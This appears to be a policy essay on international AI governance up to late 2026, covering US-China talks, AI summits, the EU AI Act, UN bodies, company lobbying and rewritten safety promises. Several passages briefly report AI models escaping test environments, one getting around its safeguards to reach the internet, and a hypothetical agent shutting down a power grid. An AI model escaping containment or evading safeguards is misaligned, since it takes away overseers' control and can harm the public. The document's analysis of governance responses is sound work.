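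None of these executives gave a probability of extinction or asked for an international limit. This is weak evidence about their private views, because a Chinese executive who called for a treaty would be telling the government how to conduct foreign policy, which is much riskier in China than in the United States.

### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. The statement is level 2 and has no legal force. Neither side can check the other's compliance, since that would mean inspecting its nuclear command system. But neither side gives up much, because no president wants a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without human approval.

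The agreement does not cover how powerful AI may become. A human can also be formally in control and still depend on a machine. If an AI system reports incoming missiles to a president and recommends a response within six minutes, the president makes the decision, but almost all his information comes from the system.

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University thought the meeting had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The two presidents also created a board to manage trade, but according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods". That excludes advanced chips and AI, so negotiators could not use the board to trade chips for safety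 limits.

The September summit in Washington produced two concrete steps. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. All of these measures are level 1.

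The channel could still prevent a war. If a Chinese company's agent escaped during a test and shut down part of an American power grid, Washington would have to guess whether this was an accident or an attack. A quick, credible message from Beijing could convince Washington that it was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government might also be slow to report an accident that exposed a weakness in its best model.

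A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts through one, but Beijing declined the call. Thorbecke would add direct contacts between companies and researchers, who could share warnings before an accident. This is sensible, though both governments would worry about leaked secrets.

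### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

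| Source | Form | What the leaders agreed or said | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, November 20 | Press conference | "Some joint guardrails", with no details | No |
| Beijing, November 19 | Official record | AI should stay under human control | Yes, but as a principle |
| Scott Bessent, November 20 | Television interview | Humans always take part in military decisions that use AI | No |

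Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific account of the agreement and the one that would matter most. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in different ways in the same interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without a human.

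These rules are very different. If a general approves an offensive and AI-guided drones then choose thousands of targets by themselves, that would satisfy the third rule but break the first. The first would also rule out many automatic missile defenses, which have to fire faster than a person can react. Neither country seems likely to give those up, so the narrower rules are more plausible.

No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that the diplomats had not finished drafting, but an earlier case gives reason for doubt. After the May summit, the White House announced shared positions on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to Arms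 Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

If Bessent is right, the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to conventional war, which is still level 2. They have put in writing only the principle Xi has repeated for years. Trump's account can't be placed on the scale, because "joint guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a limit on how fast AI is developed.

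### Would China ever agree to limits?

China accepted a limit in Lima, so some American opponents of a slowdown go too far when they say it would never sign one. Its government also has the means to enforce limits at home, though opponents often say it would never keep to a slowdown. Chinese companies must already register public chatbots with the regulator and pass a security assessment, which is closer to a license than anything in American federal law. Much of that assessment concerns political content, and it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines that tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior.

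None of this limits the pace of development, and the skeptics have better evidence on that point. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Tech Policy Press reports that the Chinese AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in 2025 and expected to grow by more than 30% in 2026.

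But the plan is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. A country could put existing models in every factory and hospital while agreeing not to train a superintelligence. A limit on frontier models alone would therefore hinder the plan less than its targets suggest.

China's answer would also depend on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their pace. China would need a year to reach today's American level, and by then the United States would have made another six months' worth of progress at the current pace, so the gap would remain. If both instead agreed to a cap at today's American level, China could catch up in six months. This gives China a reason to prefer a cap and the United States a reason to refuse one. China's rejection of Amodei's plan, which combined a slower pace with tighter chip controls, doesn't show that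 it would reject a cap.

Another criticism is that Chinese safety statements are meant to win concessions and slow America down, and some evidence supports this. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The *Qiushi* essay attacks export controls a few paragraphs after it warns about survival, and the regulator published its 2026 framework in English as well as Chinese.

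Yet a text can serve a purpose and still express a real concern. The Central Committee's decision and the agent guidelines were addressed to Chinese officials and companies, and the guidelines placed burdens on those companies. The regulator had also described loss of control in 2024, two years before Trump agreed to talks. Xi has his own reason to take the danger seriously, since a party that insists on control is unlikely to want machines it can't control. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators were suspicious of Washington too, saying it wanted AI talks because it was afraid of falling behind.

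Chip controls make both sides' motives harder to judge. On November 16, the day *Qiushi* published the essay and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted both guardrails and a bigger lead. But easing the controls might now win fewer concessions from China than it once would have. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was already allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He also thought those efforts were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips and chipmaking equipment would still be useful to offer in a negotiation.

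Beijing has not offered verification. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Offering to admit foreign inspectors to even one Chinese laboratory in exchange for the same access in America would be far better evidence of interest in a level 3 agreement than more speeches about human control. Neither government has made such an offer. An easier test comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami and could put in writing what Bessent says they agreed in Shenzhen.

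## What have Europe, other governments, the United Nations and the Vatican asked for?

On November 1, 2023, a year before Biden and Xi met in Lima, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed on a joint warning about AI at a summit in England. China and the United States both signed this warning, the Bletchley Declaration. The next three summits attracted more countries but paid less attention to AI's dangers. In the autumn of 2026, smaller groups of governments took up those dangers again outside the summits.

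### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | Danger described | What signers agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cooperate on research and meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight | Work toward shared risk thresholds |
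| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, without the US and UK | No catastrophic harm | Pursue shared priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organizations, including the US, UK and China | Security and trust in general terms | Follow voluntary principles |

All four texts are political declarations. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signers worried about misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They thus officially accepted the first premise of the argument for extinction risk, but not its conclusion. They promised to support a network of safety research and left each country to write its own policies. The word "appropriate" appears nine times, usually to leave a decision to each government. The declaration is at level 1 on the five-step scale.

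The Seoul summit came closest to setting a limit. Ministers agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless its developer reduced them. Their examples included helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Sixteen companies separately promised to set such thresholds for themselves. If governments had agreed on the thresholds and on what to do when a model crossed one, that would have been at least a level 2 agreement.

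President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the Paris summit. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the statement, which describes actions to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the summit's themes as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for Europe. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not dealt adequately with security risks and the speed of AI progress.

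India's summit moved further away from frontier risks. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted the earlier summits' emphasis on those risks with India's emphasis on growth, inclusion and sustainability. The declaration sets out seven areas for cooperation, and its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). India's technology minister said the summit had brought more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

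There was a reasonable case for changing the subject. A country with few data centers and no frontier AI company has little influence over how OpenAI trains its models, but a lot over whether its own hospitals and schools benefit from AI. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had complained that the agenda neglected the people AI was already affecting. But the summits were the only regular meetings where heads of government discussed catastrophic risk with the companies, and no other meetings replaced them.

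The longer list of signers is also weak evidence of agreement, because the declaration requires little of the governments that sign it. The United States endorsed it even though Michael Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit.

### Britain from Sunak to Burnham

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, spoke unusually directly about extinction in a speech on October 26, 2023. He quoted the one-sentence warning that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed, and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this now, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He thought governments had to understand the models first, and he set up the AI Safety Institute to test them.

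Keir Starmer's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, without mentioning extinction. In office, Starmer repeatedly delayed a bill to do this, and in January 2025 he published a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services.

A month later Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance had used the summit to attack excessive regulation. The British government objected instead that the text was too weak, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Some critics suspected the real reason was that Starmer wanted to stay close to Trump.

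Later decisions give some support to both explanations. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which fits both its stated concern with national security and the change of tone in Washington. In 2026 Britain and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That text was hardly more practical about global governance than the one Britain had refused, so the official reason for the refusal looks incomplete.

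Andy Burnham, the prime minister by late 2026, has returned to frontier risk with a more specific request than Sunak's. He wants countries to agree on independent checks and fast incident reports, which is level 2.

### Von der Leyen and the European Commission

Von der Leyen runs the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. In her annual address in September 2023, she cited the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" and called for a global panel modeled on the UN's climate panel, according to ANSA (2023). In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), delivered at Bletchley Park, she said a European AI Office would enforce common rules across all 27 member states for the most advanced models.

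By the Paris summit, von der Leyen was talking mainly about competition. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that the AI race was "far from over" and that Europe should focus on adopting the technology. On August 27, 2026, she still called AI "an economic and technological battle", according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026).

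Less than three weeks later, on September 16, von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her reason: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She referred to agents that had escaped their environments and to chief executives who wanted to slow down self-improving models. Amodei had published his plan four days earlier, and Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied his rhetoric "almost wholesale".

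In the same speech, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Her two positions are therefore compatible, because Europe can compete hard to adopt AI while asking others to build it more slowly. A slowdown would also hurt Europe less than the United States, and might give Europe time to catch up. That gives the US government a reason to discount her advice, even if she is right about the danger.

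Her offer was also milder than the slogan. In its summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promised to bring the main companies together to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts" to pace the frontier. It did not propose a speed limit. It wanted to work with other governments on testing, verification and early warning, which is level 2.

The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, which is probably the closest thing to an international rule on frontier models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the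 market. The threshold is ten times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and developers may exceed it if they meet these duties.

The Commission insists that these powers are strong enough, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and "a credible answer" to what it would do if nobody could show that a system was under control. He has a point, because the power to withdraw a model from the European market can't stop a developer from using a dangerous model only in California.

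Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was weakening its digital rules. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. The proposed delay left the frontier rules largely unchanged, so Vranken's criticism applies more to the Commission's general direction than to extinction risk.

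Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, had called for global rules before von der Leyen's speech, as Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026) reported on September 11. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she later promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. She argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

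### Macron and Modi

Macron has cared most consistently about whether Europe will have its own AI companies. In December 2023, just after the EU agreed on the AI Act, he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The French company Mistral AI was one of the few European developers that stood to lose from the Act. Macron acted on the same concern at his Paris summit.

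Modi came closer to discussing superintelligence. He told the Paris summit that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that nobody except humans held the key to humanity's future. This assumes that humans will keep control, which is what those people question. He also called for global standards that address risks and build trust, and for wide access to AI, especially in poorer countries. New Delhi's agenda a year later closely followed those priorities.

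### Two new texts in autumn 2026

On September 21, 2026, five days after von der Leyen's speech, leaders from Finland, Norway and 18 other countries published a joint appeal that she also signed, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

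The first signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France or India. Four days later, 26 countries supported the call, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

The proposed institution resembles the inspectorate that Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023, but with fewer powers. It would convene a meeting of governments when a model crossed a threshold, whereas theirs could have restricted the model's use. The call is level 2, and such a meeting could lead to level 3 if governments agreed beforehand on what would happen next. It is odd to ask companies for mandatory testing, since they can promise to test their models but only a government can make testing mandatory.

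France hosted the next attempt. On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is separate from the 2025 summit statement. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

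The signers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That goes further than the September call, which asked for mandatory tests only before release. Developers also agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and the governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

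The US and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, but two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did. Their signatures partly get around the US government's refusal to join such agreements. The signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, but the main authority over OpenAI and Anthropic is American, and the White House Accord left the companies to write their own standards. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

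Britain's decision to sign the November text is easier to explain than its decision to sign in New Delhi, because the November text covers the security questions that Britain said were missing from the 2025 statement. France's position changed more, since its government had moved the summits toward investment and was now asking companies for ways to shut down their models. Macron can reasonably say that he still wants adoption, because the signers say they aim to lay the foundations for safe adoption, but he emphasized safety much less in 2025.

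The declarations have also become more specific as the number of signers has fallen, from about 90 governments in New Delhi to nine in Paris. Many governments can easily accept a text that commits them to very little.

### The United Nations

On June 12, 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that AI developers themselves were calling AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. He said he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that states should agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control, which would limit one use of AI but not how capable AI may become.

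Guterres then appointed an advisory body, which reported in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue rather than an agency for the time being, though it said states might need an agency with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and it does not cover military uses. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's membership in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all UN member states discuss the panel's findings. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

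Both bodies are level 1. The panel is roughly what von der Leyen and Hassabis asked for in 2023, a version of the climate panel for AI. Leaders also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA that year, but nothing like it exists yet. Governments usually set up the scientific body first because they find it easier to agree on who should study a problem than on who should inspect their companies. Because the panel excludes military work, it will miss some of the systems that rival governments most want to know about.

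### A treaty that exists and one that a pope wanted

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and the first signers included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. The treaty takes effect only after five signers ratify it, including at least three Council members, and it binds only the states that ratify.

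Those states must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, a government that uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit would have to assess the risks to claimants, keep records and give people an effective way to challenge a decision. Each state also decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and must consider whether to ban them.

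The convention barely addresses extinction risk. It does not limit computing power, capabilities or the speed of development. It exempts national security, does not cover national defense and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, so a company training a dangerous model would usually fall outside it. States can also choose how they apply it to private companies. Although it is a treaty, it is level 2 at most.

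In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Pope Francis had urged states to adopt a broader agreement, "a binding international treaty" regulating how AI is developed and used. His concerns included surveillance, discrimination, unemployment and autonomous weapons. He also warned that technical progress was giving people some options that could endanger human survival, though he was speaking of technology in general. The convention meets his request for a binding text but covers the use of AI much better than its development. In January 2025, the Vatican published a longer document that described some researchers' fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity itself.

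Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". He chose his name partly to recall Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the Industrial Revolution. In July 2025 the Vatican sent a message on his behalf asking for coordinated local and global governance of AI. This request is less specific than Francis's call for a treaty, because governance can include voluntary standards.

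### Who names extinction, and who asks for limits?

In the table, a dash means that none of the statements described here contains such a warning or request.

| Leader | Named a threat to humanity's survival | Wanted binding rules | Wanted a binding limit on capability or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Yes, in 2023 | – | – |
| Starmer | – | Yes, in the 2024 manifesto | – |
| Von der Leyen | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, the AI Act | – |
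| Macron | – | – | – |
| Modi | – | – | – |
| Guterres | Yes, in 2023 | Yes, on autonomous weapons | – |
| Francis | From technology in general | Yes, a treaty | – |
| Leo XIV | – | – | – |

Warnings about extinction and promises of regulation did not always come from the same politicians. Sunak warned about extinction but opposed quick regulation, while Starmer's party promised regulation without giving the warning. The three leaders who named the danger from AI all repeated what scientists and executives had said in spring 2023, and none offered an estimate of their own. Their statements are evidence that governments had heard the one-sentence warning, but not that they had checked it.

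The joint texts of 2026 mention loss of control, misalignment and unauthorized access, but not extinction. By then governments had real incidents to describe. An official can ask a company to test whether a model escapes its test environment, but not whether it will end humanity. The milder wording probably also attracted more signers.

None of the eight leaders asked for a binding limit on how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance. One likely reason is that their countries train few of the leading models. Even if every government on the September list had agreed to a strict cap on training, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek could all have continued training models in their home countries.

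## Do the leaders' actions match their words, and what explains the changes?

Governments have set almost no limits on how fast AI may advance, so much depends on what companies choose to do and what they ask of lawmakers. Companies whose leaders signed the extinction warning have lobbied against AI laws and rewritten their own safety promises, and one executive helped fund campaigns against regulation, though some companies also made real sacrifices in 2026.

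### Lobbying in Brussels and Sacramento

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The employees worried that the EU's planned AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would impose strict duties of transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed the meeting and the paper after a freedom of information request.

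OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The European Parliament's version of the law, approved in June 2023, omitted the amendment and included an exemption much like the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goals.

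This could be consistent with Altman's calls for global regulation as he toured world capitals that spring, though it looks like hypocrisy. The paper is eight months older than his request for licenses, and it concerned a model far below any threshold he later proposed. He could want inspectors for superintelligence without thinking that a program for drafting exam questions needs them.

Other details are harder to excuse. In the paper, OpenAI described its safeguards and suggested that these should keep its systems out of the strict category, which amounts to asking officials to trust the company. In May 2023, Altman told senators that a regulator should be able to put a company out of business. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

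California's legislators passed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train and to keep the ability to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it that September.

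OpenAI's preference for federal rules fits what Altman asked for in 2023. But less than eight months after the veto, he told the Senate that requiring federal approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI had already rejected state rules on the grounds that they should be federal, so his opposition to the strongest federal rule left legislators with few options.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, the weaker disclosure law that Newsom signed in September 2025, matched what Amodei wanted at the time. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed European or federal arrangements.

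### Money in the midterm elections

The AI industry spent far more visibly on the 2026 elections, through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

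A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition keeps Anthropic from funding campaigns directly, but a grant for a group's other work can free its unrestricted donations for advertising.

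The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

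In November the network also lost its most expensive competitive race. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) adds the cryptocurrency industry's committees for a total of $250 million and finds that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

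Brockman's donation is the clearest conflict between words and actions in this whole record. In 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate that could restrict the use of AI systems. Two years later he began funding a committee that went on to campaign against the co-author of a much milder state law. He could say that he wanted one national law instead of fifty state laws. But Leading the Future wanted the national law to be light, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. (The backing from OpenAI's side was Brockman's own money, not the company's.)

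Around the end of September 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the decision to pressure from employees. Other donors were also holding back, and Leading the Future received nothing new that quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, criticizing its results rather than its purpose.

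All this money concerned American law, not a treaty, but a government that can't make its own companies publish their safety plans is in a poor position to promise China that those companies will slow down.

### Promises that companies rewrote

In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Their policies were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. A month later, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Two of them were not among the original sixteen, so about six of the original signers were late. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

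A published safety policy does little to bind a company that can change it later. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further by dropping a commitment. Its first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not, and said it would instead consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Quartz reported that Anthropic presented the change as a response to a political climate in which national competitiveness took priority over precaution.

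The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for reckless competitors. Anthropic had a serious reason for the change, since stopping while others continue may only change who leads. But that objection was just as obvious in 2023. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop when stopping became inconvenient, which is when such a promise is most valuable.

Four months after dropping a limit on its own AI development in February, Anthropic called for a way for all the leading developers to slow or pause together. The two decisions are consistent, because in both cases Anthropic was saying that it would not stop alone. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told CNN that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

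### What did the companies give up in 2026?

| Step | Cost to the company | Why it is weaker evidence than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Later revenue, part of its lead | Only the company knows its original schedule |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slower research after each new frontier model | Older models keep working during the wait |
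| OpenAI's training pauses | Lost research time | They followed security failures |
| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Later access to public investors | There were also market reasons to wait |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no accident forced the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 people to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

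Suppose Anthropic's next model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, a figure invented for illustration. A six-week delay would lose the company about $2.3 billion, though customers might simply wait. But Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. For a company worth over $1 trillion, that is a gain of more than $70 billion on paper.

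Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss. The delay is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company might well have accepted it too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Amodei said the 14-day wait may grow over time, which could make it a better test.

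OpenAI paused training for a different reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had stopped frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) added that releases would slow as well. In September OpenAI delayed training again after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. No law required these pauses, but any sensible company would fix such failures before continuing, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of extinction than a pause without an accident would be.

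Altman said on September 11 that "given everything happening with safety", this would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and he ruled out doing so in 2026. But as early as June, OpenAI was reportedly leaning toward waiting until 2027. A top consideration then was SpaceX, whose shares jumped after it went public and then quickly fell, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. OpenAI was already close to deciding to wait, and safety may have been the better reason to give.

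Anthropic went public in November, selling shares at $83 each. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The sale adds pressure to race, because the new investors expect growth and may object to the next delay. It also has some safety benefits, since a public company has to disclose its risks and investors can sue if it misleads them. Amodei never promised to stay private, so going public didn't break his word, but he accepted a new source of the pressure he complains about.

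### Racing while asking for a slowdown

An executive can really fear AI and still build it, though critics often say that such an executive would stop. In a simple example that shows why, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers measure how good the result is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
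| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A chief executive in this position can sincerely ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing until there is one.

Now suppose that inspectors always catch a company that races, and that it then loses 2. Racing alone is worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for slowing together. Racing against another racer is worth 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 for slowing alone. Slowing is now better whatever the other company does, even though neither company has become more cautious or generous.

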